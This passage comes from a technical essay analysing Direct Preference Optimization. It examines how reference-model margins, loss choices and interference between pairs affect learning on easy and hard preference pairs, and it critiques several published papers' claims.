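Standard DPO is the special case γ = β. Cho separates the two because a reference model can become more or less confident without changing how it ranks responses. For example, squaring all of its response probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one keeps every response's rank but doubles every reference margin, so a pair at −3 moves to −6. In standard DPO, this changes the targets. Cho thinks only the relative ranking should matter, and when γ is separate from β, halving γ cancels the change.

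The same derivation as for standard DPO gives a pair weight of σ(γΔref − βΔθ). At the start of a standard run Δθ equals Δref, so the starting weight is σ((γ − β)Δref). With β = 0.1, two pairs with reference margins of +20 and −20 start with these weights:

| γ | Reference margin +20 | Reference margin −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 (standard DPO) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
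| 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Training starts with more weight on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly if γ is above β, and on pairs it ranks wrongly if γ is below β. All pairs start with equal weight only if γ = β. DPO sets γ = β because its implicit reward multiplies the policy's and the reference model's log-likelihoods by the same β. Equal starting weights are thus a by-product of the derivation, and a small change to the loss makes them unequal.

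The scale γ also moves the target, the value of Δθ at which the weight is 1/2, to (γ/β)Δref, so a smaller γ brings every target closer to zero. The policy ranks a pair correctly when its loss is below −log σ(−γΔref), which is 0.693 for every pair when γ = 0.

Repeating the gradient-flow calculation with γ gives a time to correction of g + e^(γg)(1 − e^(−βg))/β. For an error of 50 and β = 0.1, that is 60 units at γ = 0, 171 at γ = 0.05, 1,524 at the standard γ = 0.1, and about 219,000 at γ = 0.2. Small changes in the reference model's influence can therefore determine whether training corrects a badly misranked pair in a reasonable time.

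Lowering γ reduces the reference model's influence on every pair, including those it ranks well. Yuan and colleagues instead propose setting the reference margin to zero only where it is negative. Chen and colleagues also scaled the reference term, training Pythia-2.8B with nine scale values from 0 to 2. Their formula multiplies the scale by β, so a scale of 1 corresponds to Cho's γ = β.

### Cho's hinge loss

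To simplify the analysis, Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero beyond a certain point:

max(0, γΔref − βΔθ)

This loss is zero once Δθ is at least (γ/β)Δref. When γ = β, it equals β times the margin ranking loss that Yang and colleagues obtain from DPO in the limit of large β.

In Cho's analysis, γ determines which pairs contribute to learning. With γ = 0, a pair contributes as long as the policy ranks it wrongly. With a very large γ, a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly contributes almost nothing, because its target is so far below zero that the policy has already met it. A pair that the reference ranks correctly contributes until the policy's margin reaches the scaled-up reference margin. So if the policy starts as a copy of the reference, nearly all learning comes from pairs it already ranks correctly. Cho calls this a weird way to regularise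 a model (to keep it close to where it started).

Cho presents the large-γ case as "(almost) original DPO", but standard DPO has γ = β. At that setting, the hinge loss starts at zero for every pair because each pair begins exactly at its target, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. He infers from this that there would be almost no learning, and adds that the loss of original DPO would also start very close to zero, "resulting in a very small amount of learning".

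That inference doesn't hold for the logistic loss, which starts at 0.693 with a weight of 1/2 on every pair. Cai and colleagues show that the weight then decreases continuously as z increases, at a rate of σ(z)σ(−z), where z is β times the relative margin. The rate starts at 1/4, so with β = 0.1 a gain of 1 lowers the weight by only about 0.025. The hinge loss is a good approximation only when β is large compared with typical gains. The logistic weight falls below 0.05 after a gain of 3 at β = 1, but only after a gain of about 30 at β = 0.1.

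The lack of learning at the start is also specific to Cho's version of the hinge. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and several related methods as different loss functions of the same relative margin. It requires each function to slope downwards at a relative margin of zero, so that training initially pushes the pair in the right direction. Cho's hinge with γ = β fails this requirement because its corner is exactly at zero. The standard hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β(Δθ − Δref)), meets it because the added 1 moves the corner to a relative margin of 1/β.

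With the standard hinge, every pair has full weight until its gain reaches 1/β, and none after that. At β = 0.1 the limit is a gain of 10, so a pair that starts at −3 ends at +7, but one that starts at −20 stops at −10 and is still ranked wrongly. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, has the same problem. In the form that Tang and colleagues give, its loss is lowest at a gain of exactly 1/β, and training reduces any larger gain. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference error exceeds this target gain, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

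The logistic loss has no such stopping point. Tang and colleagues observe that it keeps pushing the margin wider without limit when the preferences are perfectly separable, and that the paper introducing IPO treats this as a failure of DPO. But for a badly misranked pair trained on its own, DPO eventually corrects the ranking, even if slowly, because the loss keeps widening the margin, while the standard hinge and IPO leave the ranking wrong.

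## What happens to easy and hard pairs during training

The time-to-correction formula describes one pair trained alone. In a real run, tens of thousands of pairs change the same parameters, so an update on one pair also moves the margins of others. If equal weights were the only factor, easy and hard pairs would gain equally, so any difference in their gains must come from something else.

However, a difference in gains is not enough to confirm Jang's criticism. Showing under-training requires evidence that the policy still ranks some hard pairs wrongly when training stops, and would have ranked them correctly if they had received a larger share of the updates. Showing over-training requires evidence that the extra margin on easy pairs is useless or harmful. Most published measurements cover only margins and rankings.

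### Rankings during a run

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each model. These models, released between 2019 and 2023, are far weaker than current ones. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. They sorted 1,000 training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model ranked the pair correctly and whether the policy did so at the current step.

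In the Pythia run that the paper describes in most detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) was lowest. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached that point after one pass through the data. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the validation loss was rising again.

As training went on, the loss fell and the relative margin rose in every group of training pairs except the one where a correct ranking had turned wrong. The hard pairs that stayed misranked therefore improved on average, but not enough to be ranked correctly.

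Large errors in the reference model could explain much of the low correction rate, even if training raised every pair's margin equally. Suppose reference margins follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the standard deviation of 46.69 that Yang and colleagues measured for a newer model on UltraFeedback. If every margin rose by exactly 5.9, the loss at β = 0.1 would fall from 0.693 to 0.441, but only 10% of the misranked pairs would become correctly ranked. Correcting a third of them would require raising every margin by 20.

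Even so, the experiment is reasonable evidence that DPO under-trains on hard pairs in practice. Developers often stop training when validation loss is lowest, and at that point the policy still misranked more than 90% of the pairs it had misranked at the start. Longer training corrected more of them, but performance on held-out pairs worsened at the same time. The experiment gives no comparable evidence of over-training on easy pairs, because validation loss is an average over all pairs and doesn't show which ones made it rise.

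The individual pairs that Chen and colleagues report come closer to the pattern Jang expected. Two pairs with reference margins of about +676 and +562, which needed no correction, ended with average losses of 0.16 and 0.052. If β was 0.1, those losses correspond to margin gains of about 18 and 29. The three very hard pairs from the previous section ended with average losses above the starting value. But Chen and colleagues selected all five pairs for their extreme reference margins, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

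### Rankings in finished models

Chen and colleagues also measured the ranking accuracy of open models on six preference datasets. Most scored below 60%, including models that had already been through preference training. The exception was a synthetic dataset that seems to be easy for almost any language model. Most models reached over 90% on it with length-normalised likelihoods, whether or not they had any preference training. The UltraFeedback scores, between 1% and 4%, are much less bad than they look, because a prompt counts as correct only if the model puts all four responses in the right order, which a random ordering achieves 4.2% of the time.

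Two model families in the comparison, Zephyr and Tulu 2, include versions from before and after DPO:

| Model and dataset | Likelihood | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, HH-RLHF test | summed | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, HH-RLHF test | length-normalised | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B, HH-RLHF test | summed | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Tulu 2 7B, HH-RLHF test | length-normalised | 51.8% | 51.4% |
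| Zephyr 7B, Alpaca Farm | summed | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Tulu 2 7B, Alpaca Farm | summed | 41.9% | 42.1% |

With samples of 1,000 pairs, each HH-RLHF figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. Because both models went through DPO on UltraFeedback, the table measures how well DPO carried over to unfamiliar pairs and is only weak evidence about hard pairs in the training data.

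To judge how low these accuracies are, Chen and colleagues calculated what a perfect optimiser would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the policy that minimises the DPO loss exactly has the margin

Δ* = Δref + (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α))

The second term is the gain that the votes justify. With β = 0.1, a vote of three to one justifies a gain of 11. A unanimous vote would justify an infinite gain, so the researchers counted it as 99.9%, which limits the gain to 69. Using β values from 0.01 to 10, they applied the formula to Alpaca Farm, where four people had rated each pair. The median idealised accuracy for summed likelihoods was between 93% and 99%, while the preference-trained models actually scored between 40% and 42%.

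The size of this gap is doubtful. At β = 10, even a near-unanimous vote raises the margin by only 0.69. Before DPO, Zephyr ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly, but its lowest idealised accuracy is 90%. For both figures to be right, the reference model would have to misrank almost half of all the pairs by less than 0.69, which is implausible for likelihoods summed over whole responses.

Later measurements with newer models confirm that wrong rankings are common, although they disagree about how common. Yuan and colleagues computed summed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, an SFT model, and a model trained with Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares length-normalised likelihoods. The stronger versions had higher margins overall, but even the SimPO model misranked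 roughly 45% of pairs, as noted in the previous section. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate an assumption they find in DPO's derivation, that the ideal policy prefers the chosen response. A pair can violate this assumption only if the reference model misranks it, so at least 45.5% of pairs must have had negative reference margins.

Yuan and colleagues then ran DPO on the SFT version. At the end of the run, the policy ranked 55.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports higher accuracies after DPO on the same dataset. When training began from a base model with SFT, accuracy was 64.7% for Llama-3-8B and 69.7% for Mistral-7B. It was 79.2% and 82.2% when training began from the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. For those versions, Deng, Feng and Lei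 built the training pairs from the model's own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of five.

The gap between 55.9% and 64.7% for the same base model may come from differences in training or in how ranking accuracy was measured. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the likelihood of the whole response. They treat a length-normalised comparison as equivalent, but the two can rank a pair differently.

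Deng and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of an "Overfitting-Underfitting Dilemma". By overfitting they mean excessively large gradients on correctly ranked pairs, which is close to Jang's over-training. Their accuracy figures don't measure this kind of overfitting. A model that had overfitted in the usual sense should do worse on unfamiliar prompts than on test pairs like those in training. In all four setups, the DPO model did better on the unfamiliar prompts, for example 83.0% against 69.7% for Mistral-7B, probably because the test sets differ in difficulty.

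### Margins at the two extremes

Jang trained Mistral-7B-Base and Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Jang then took the fifth of the evaluation pairs with the highest reference margins and the fifth with the lowest, and compared each group's average margin before and after training. With DPO, the average margin rose markedly in the top fifth and fell in the bottom fifth for both models.

The most direct evidence for Jang's claim is that easy pairs became easier during training while hard pairs became harder. Equal weighting alone doesn't predict that hard pairs would become harder. A pair's weight is never negative, so something else must have caused the decline.

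But DPO never trained on these pairs, which were held out for evaluation. The fall in the bottom fifth shows that what the model learned from other pairs did not help it on new hard pairs. It doesn't show that hard pairs in the training data received too little training. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, hard training pairs that stayed misranked did improve on average. Both results can hold because a model can improve on the hard pairs it trains on without improving on new ones.

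A second difficulty is that Jang measured length-normalised margins, while DPO trains summed ones. During training, the two margins can move in opposite directions, as in this example of a chosen response with 100 tokens and a rejected response with 200:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, summed | −150 | −160 |
| Rejected response, summed | −200 | −215 |
| Summed margin | +50 | +55 |
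| Chosen response, per token | −1.500 | −1.600 |
| Rejected response, per token | −1.000 | −1.075 |
| Length-normalised margin | −0.500 | −0.525 |

This pair is easy by the summed margin, which has grown by 5, and its DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. But the pair is hard by Jang's measure, and has become harder. This can happen when the chosen response is the shorter one and training lowers the likelihood of both responses, which Chen and colleagues note DPO often does.

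Jang's pattern could also arise if DPO treated all the pairs the same way. Suppose training multiplied every per-token log-likelihood by 1.2. A margin of +0.5 would grow to +0.6, and one of −0.5 would fall to −0.6. The top fifth would rise and the bottom fifth would fall, simply because the model's existing preferences had become more extreme. Cho gives a similar example, in which squaring the response probabilities doubles every margin.

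Summed margins seem to have moved differently in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They tracked the average policy margin on all evaluation pairs with a negative reference margin, under both DPO and their modification of it. They describe the increase under their modification as faster and higher, which suggests that the margin rose under DPO as well. Their group includes mildly misranked pairs, whereas Jang's bottom fifth contains only the lowest margins, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Still, it would be premature to conclude from Jang's result that DPO generally lowers the summed margins of hard pairs, the quantity it trains.

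A different kind of hard pair appears in RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the quality of a response from its style. The better response has the better style in an easy pair and the worse style in a hard one. Deng and colleagues report these ranking accuracies:

| Starting model | DPO, easy | DPO, hard | SimPO, easy | SimPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 89.8% | 18.7% | 86.3% | 23.5% |
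| Llama3-8B-Base | 91.6% | 15.0% | 87.5% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.3% | 12.9% | 89.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 89.6% | 15.1% | 86.1% | 22.4% |

An accuracy of 15% is far below chance. These models usually prefer the response with the better style, even if its content is worse. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO overfitting simple patterns and underfitting difficult ones. But the gap is nearly the same with SimPO, which has no reference model and therefore no badly placed target. SimPO's accuracy on hard pairs is 5 to 8 points higher, but its gap between easy and hard pairs is still more than 60 points. The table also has no scores from before preference training, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap training created.

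### Why equal weights lead to unequal gains

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what a single DPO step does to each response in a pair. (Hui Yuan led this work, and Suqin Yuan led the work on premature satisfaction.) Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, w the pair weight and η the learning rate. The step changes the parameters by ηβw(g_w − g_l). For a small step, the change in any log-likelihood is approximately the dot product of its gradient with this change in the parameters:

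- chosen response: ηβw(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)
- rejected response: ηβw(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)
- policy margin: ηβw‖g_w − g_l‖²

The change in each response's log-likelihood depends partly on the gradient of the other response, an effect that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Suppose the chosen response's gradient g_w has length 1, the rejected response's gradient g_l has length 2, and their dot product is 1.2. Leaving out the common factor, the chosen response's log-likelihood changes by −0.2 and the rejected one's by −2.8. The margin grows by 2.6 even though the chosen response becomes less likely. On a dataset of summaries, the researchers found that both log-likelihoods tended to rise with Mistral 7B and fall with Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in both cases.

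To this approximation, a pair's own update changes its margin by a square multiplied by positive numbers, so the update never lowers the margin. If the margin of a hard training pair falls, the cause must be updates on other pairs or steps too large for the approximation to hold.

The same expression shows why pairs with equal weights can gain at different rates. When g_w and g_l both have length 1, ‖g_w − g_l‖² is 2 if they are at right angles but 0.2 if their dot product is 0.9, so the pair gains a tenth as much in the second case. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that, in simplified models, the dot product grows as the two responses share more tokens. A pair whose responses differ in only a few words may therefore gain slowly, even if those words are important. The gain also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Houliston and colleagues point to larger updates on unlikely responses, and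 measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest that harder pairs may begin with smaller gradients.

Another proposed cause, gradient imbalance, doesn't explain unequal gains. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The derivative for the chosen response divided by the derivative for the rejected one is

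−πθ(y_l | x) / πθ(y_w | x)

When the policy ranks a pair correctly, the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the rejected response than to that of the chosen one. With a policy margin of +3, it is about 20 times as sensitive. The paper concludes that DPO concentrates too much on rejected responses. But the ratio reverses for misranked pairs, so with a margin of −3 the loss is about 20 times as sensitive to the probability of the chosen response.

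These sensitivities don't directly determine the parameter updates. Ma and colleagues analyse the updates in a simplified model where each response has its own score and the gradients of all scores are equal in length and at right angles. In that model, a step on one pair raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, in proportion to the pair weight. The margin therefore grows equally for easy and hard pairs with the same weight. The imbalance may affect how probability moves between responses, but under these assumptions it doesn't make easy pairs progress faster.

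The assumption of right angles rules out interference between pairs, which is probably the more important cause of unequal progress. The formula for a single pair extends easily to this case. A step on pair j changes the parameters by ηβw_j∇Δ_j, where Δ_j is the policy margin of pair j. The margin of another pair i therefore changes by approximately

ηβw_j(∇Δ_i · ∇Δ_j)

Training on pair j helps pair i if their gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposing directions.

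Pairs with equal weights can still change differently during training, because each pair's update also affects the margins of the others. Suppose a batch has ten pairs, all with a weight of 1/2 and a margin gradient of length 1. Nine of the gradients point in the same direction, and the tenth has a dot product of −0.5 with each of them. Leaving out common factors, the margin of each of the nine rises by 1 from its own update and by 8 from the other eight, and falls by 0.5 from the tenth pair's, for a net gain of 8.5. The tenth pair's margin rises by 1 from its own update but falls by 4.5 from the other nine, for a net loss of 3.5.

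DPO's changing weights eventually correct this. The nine pairs' weights shrink as their margins rise, and the tenth pair's weight grows as its margin falls. In a numerical solution of the example with β = 0.1 and fixed gradients, the tenth pair's margin falls by about 5 before it starts to rise, by which time the other margins have each risen by 18. It returns to its starting value only when the others have risen by about 29, so if training stops earlier, the tenth pair ends with a lower margin than it started with. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO corrected rankings mostly after the validation loss had begun to rise, though gradients in a real model change during training.

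The tenth pair in this example doesn't need to have a negative reference margin. Interference therefore explains unequal gains on easy and hard pairs only if the pairs that the reference model misranks also tend to conflict with the majority. This is plausible where the model has learned a general preference, such as for a certain style, that is right for most pairs and wrong for a few.

When preference pairs conflict, the number on each side can decide the outcome. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with a single-parameter policy that chooses between responses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so B is best and C is worst. Raising θ widens the margin of A over C but narrows the margins of B over A and B over C.

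In one experiment, the data had 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other kind. DPO ended at θ = 0.40, with probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.32 for C. B, the best response, had become the least likely. The average reward was 0.895, below the 1.0 of a policy that gives all three responses equal probability. With 10 comparisons of each kind, DPO ended at θ = −0.43, B had a probability of 0.48 and the average reward was 1.17.

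We can predict the direction of both results from the initial weights. If every pair has a weight of 1/2 and every label follows the true ranking, the push on θ is proportional to 50 − 5 − 2 × 5 = 35 in the first experiment and 10 − 10 − 2 × 10 = −20 in the second. The factor of 2 appears because B's margin over A changes twice as fast as the other margins. The policy trained on the balanced data also gets one comparison wrong, giving C a higher probability than A, although the paper presents that data as free of the failure. No value of θ satisfies all three comparisons. A large language model has far more freedom to satisfy conflicting pairs, so the frequency of each pair should matter less there, particularly in long training runs.

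Some distinctions also move the parameters faster than others, regardless of how often they appear. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), Im and Li call a behaviour more distinguishable when the model's internal features separate its positive and negative examples more clearly. They prove a limit on how far a set of model weights can move in t steps of DPO. The limit is proportional to t · d^(s − 1/2), where d is the number of feature dimensions and s measures distinguishability. With 4,096 dimensions, raising s by 0.1 makes the limit 2.3 times as high.

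An upper limit only shows how fast the weights could change, but Im and Li also measured the actual change for five behaviours. The weights moved significantly faster for the more distinguishable ones. If one dataset contains both more and less distinguishable behaviours, the more distinguishable ones are likely to determine most of the early updates.

This could explain part of the RM-Bench result. Style is often easy to detect, and if the better response also has the better style in most training pairs, the model learns to favour good style. This preference raises the margin on new pairs where style and content agree and lowers it where they conflict, even if DPO gives every training pair the same weight. A direct test would compare the margin gradients of pairs where style and content agree with those of pairs where they conflict.

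## Whether equal treatment is a mistake

Jang expects a good method to train harder on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. That makes sense if the policy should end up ranking every pair correctly, but the DPO objective has a different end point. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the policy that minimises the loss has the margin

Δ* = Δref + (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α))

Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues, the formula from the previous section, also provides the main defence of DPO. Its second term, the gain justified by the raters' votes, doesn't depend on Δref. If raters favour the chosen response equally strongly in an easy pair and a hard pair, both pairs should therefore gain the same amount.

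### Votes as evidence

Suppose a share α of the labels on a pair favours the chosen response and the rest favour the other one. With z = β(Δθ − Δref), the average loss on the pair is

−α log σ(z) − (1 − α) log σ(−z)

Its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − α, which is zero when σ(z) = α. Solving for Δθ gives the formula above. During training, the net upward push on the margin is proportional to the negative of this derivative, α − σ(z). This factor starts at α − 1/2 on every pair, whatever the reference margin. If three in four raters prefer the same response, it starts at 0.25 and, at β = 0.1, reaches zero once the margin has grown by 11.

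These are the policy margins at the optimum for β = 0.1:

| Reference margin | 60% prefer chosen | 75% prefer chosen | 90% prefer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +7.1 | +14.0 | +25.0 |
| −3 | +1.1 | +8.0 | +19.0 |
| −20 | −15.9 | −9.0 | +2.0 |
| −50 | −45.9 | −39.0 | −28.0 |

At β = 0.1, a three-to-one majority of raters corrects a reference error of 3 but not one of 20. The pair that starts at −20 should end at −9, still ranked wrongly, and training past that point would move the policy away from the optimum. To correct an error of size g, the majority's share of raters must exceed σ(βg), which increases with β. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 57% for an error of 3, 88% for an error of 20 and 99.3% for an error of 50. At β = 0.01, 62% is enough even for an error of 50.

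Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why one might want equal treatment. The best policy for the RLHF objective, πref · exp(r/β) rescaled, has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For two responses, the new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the evidence. Similarly, a medical test that multiplies the odds of a disease by 9 does so whether the disease was likely or unlikely beforehand, so a doctor has no reason to give the result more weight for a patient who seemed unlikely to have it.

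DPO multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a three-to-one vote (α = 0.75) multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each favoring the chosen response three to one, would have the same effect, so DPO already gives one vote generous weight.

Korbak and colleagues also give a reason for keeping the prior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and it destroys the variety of the original model's text. The reference model's likelihoods contain much of its information about fluent language, and a few votes on two responses are too little evidence to justify discarding it.

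The analogy is imperfect because a doctor's prior is a belief about whether the patient is ill, while the reference model's likelihood is the probability of writing a response, not a belief about how good the response is. Someone who wants the policy to rank pairs by quality may reasonably refuse to treat that likelihood as evidence. The Bayesian view also doesn't settle the value of β, which determines whether an error of 20 should survive a three-to-one vote. Korbak and colleagues concede that the view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

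They also distinguish fine-tuning that fails because the target distribution is wrong from fine-tuning that fails because training doesn't reach the target. The Bayesian argument supports DPO's target, while Jang's prediction of over- and under-training is mostly about whether training reaches it.

### One label per pair

Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, so training proceeds as if α were 1, and the formula gives an infinite margin. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single vote with a unanimous preference. An infinite margin is justified only if the preference is unanimous, so a pair with a single vote needs a better estimate of α, for instance from more raters.

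Korbak and colleagues cite earlier RLHF studies in which two annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If every pair had the same α, two annotators would agree with probability α² + (1 − α)², so these rates correspond to α of about 0.80 and 0.83. At β = 0.1, the justified gains would be 14 and 16, whereas fitting the recorded labels exactly would require an unlimited gain on the same pairs.

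With only one label per pair, DPO's optimum no longer keeps any pair near its reference margin. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this point to Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO. In RLHF, the separately fitted reward model usually keeps the rewards moderate. DPO loses this important source of regularisation by removing the reward model, so the policy may converge to always giving the same answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the criticism as overfitting to the preferences and neglecting the KL term. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting in a small synthetic problem, where IPO avoided it.

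IPO removes the infinite margin while still treating easy and hard pairs alike. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective that rewards an increasing function of q, the probability that a response wins a comparison, and subtracts a KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum is the same as DPO's. The margin can be infinite because the log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1. IPO uses q itself, so the optimal margin is Δref plus 1/τ times the difference between the two responses' average win probabilities, where τ is IPO's counterpart of β. The gain over Δref can't exceed 1/τ and is the same for easy and hard pairs.

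The labels in DPO don't limit how large the gain can grow, so the length of training has to. In the earlier calculation for a pair trained alone at β = 0.1, the gain reaches 11 after 31 units of time and 20 after 84. A three-to-one vote would have produced the first gain, and a vote of 88% the second. Stopping early thus amounts to assuming the same level of agreement on every pair, which is crude but still treats the pairs equally.

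Similar pairs can also have the same effect as repeated votes on one pair. Suppose four prompts each offer a formal and a casual answer, three of the four labels favour the formal one, and the model can't tell the prompts apart. It must then give all four the same gain in favour of formality, and the loss is lowest at a gain of 11, just as it would be if four raters had split three to one on a single pair. A large model can eventually tell the prompts apart and memorise each label. Such memorisation may partly explain why validation loss in most of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 and Pythia runs was lowest after the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice.

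*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping at a chosen KL distance as an implicit form of KL regularisation, but expresses doubt that Korbak and colleagues' formal result carries over to it. The doubt is justified for DPO, because the Bayesian argument supports equal gains for equal evidence, while DPO guarantees only that pairs with equal gains get equal weights. Interference between pairs can make the actual gains very unequal, and some of the very hard pairs in HH-RLHF lost margin. A Bayesian update never lowers the odds of the response that the evidence favours, so the pairs that lost margin count against DPO even if one fully accepts its objective.

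### Does the match with RLHF require correct rankings?

The defence assumes that DPO and RLHF share an optimum. Yang and colleagues dispute this for exactly the pairs at issue. They argue that DPO's derivation depends on a hidden assumption: the best policy for the RLHF objective must give every chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. If r_w and r_l are the true rewards of the two responses, this requires

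Δref > −(r_w − r_l)/β

for every pair. According to their Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if this condition holds. Where it fails, RLHF still balances reward against drift, while DPO merely improves on the reference model.

Suppose β = 0.1, Δref = −20, and 75% of raters prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log 3, or about 1.10. The condition requires a reference margin above −11, so this pair fails it. The RLHF optimum is Δ* = −20 + 11 = −9, so the best policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

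DPO's derivation replaces the reward gap with β(Δ* − Δref), which here is 0.1 × (−9 + 20) = 1.1. This is the correct reward gap, and σ(1.1) gives the correct preference probability of 75%. The substitution works because it uses only the change from the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model requires the chosen response to have the higher reward, which it does here, but doesn't require the policy to make that response more likely. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds whatever the sign of Δ*, but maintain that the objectives still differ.

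If 75% of the labels favour the chosen response, however, the average DPO loss on this pair is also lowest at −9. The two methods have the same optimum and misrank the same pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* and *FestDPO* (2026) state that the methods share an optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, and they set no condition on the reference model's ranking.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 reaches a different result because it changes assumptions about the labels partway through. To show the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues use labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities. To show it is necessary, they take the RLHF optimum, raise the margin of a violating pair slightly, and observe that the DPO loss falls. This step assumes that every label favours the chosen response.

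In the example, raising the margin from −9 to −8 lowers the loss from 0.288 to 0.264 if all labels favour the chosen response. If a quarter of them favour the other response, the same increase raises the average loss from 0.5623 to 0.5633. The second step also never uses the violated condition. For a pair with a reference margin of +3 and an optimum of +14, raising the margin from +14 to +15 changes the loss by the same amounts. DPO's optimum differs from that of RLHF with finite rewards on every pair if the labels are one-sided, and on no pair if they are Bradley–Terry labels. Whether the reference ranks the pair correctly doesn't matter in either case, so the theorem doesn't hold as stated.

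*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* identifies an important condition for the equivalence, which is that the model can express the true reward. According to its first proposition, DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry data finds the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, counting each pair as often as it occurs in the data. If the true reward is among them, DPO finds it and produces the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons are common, as in the three-response example in the previous section. The reference in that example gave all three responses equal probability, so this dependence can arise even when the reference misranks no pairs.

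Yang and colleagues are partly right. Their condition correctly identifies the pairs that the target itself ranks wrongly, and developers can't detect this problem from a falling loss. But the KL penalty causes it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix that RLHF's best policy misranks the same pairs. They consider the problem easier to diagnose in RLHF, where developers can adjust β or improve the reward model, but developers can adjust β in DPO too.

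Their estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition is also doubtful. It uses an average reward correction, (r_w − r_l)/β, of only 0.20. At β = 0.1, this is a reward gap of 0.02, which implies that raters prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. The reward scores they used are probably on a different scale from the one the Bradley–Terry model requires. If the reference margins follow a bell curve with the reported spread, a correction of 11, equivalent to 75% of raters preferring the chosen response, would reduce the violations to about 37%. A correction of 22, equivalent to 90%, would reduce them to about 28%, which is still a large share.

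Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with deliberately damaged reference models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of the dataset and then ran DPO on the rest:

| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs with negative reference margin | Length-controlled win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% |

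They conclude that stronger damage led to worse performance, but the win rate rises slightly between the last two rows. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of misranking, because a model trained on bad answers also writes worse ones before DPO begins, and each increase in damage left less data for DPO.

### Long responses and wrong rankings

The case for extra training on hard pairs also depends on a negative reference margin being a mistake. Often the margin may be negative only because the chosen response is longer. At an average log-likelihood of −1 per token, 50 extra tokens lower the margin by 50, slightly more than one standard deviation of the reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured.

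Chen and colleagues report ranking accuracy with and without length normalisation. Across the 14 models in their detailed results, the ranges were:

| Dataset | Summed | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | 35–36% | 56–60% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | 23–25% | 41–45% |
| HH-RLHF, test | 46–47% | 50–53% |
| Alpaca Farm | 39–42% | 50–56% |

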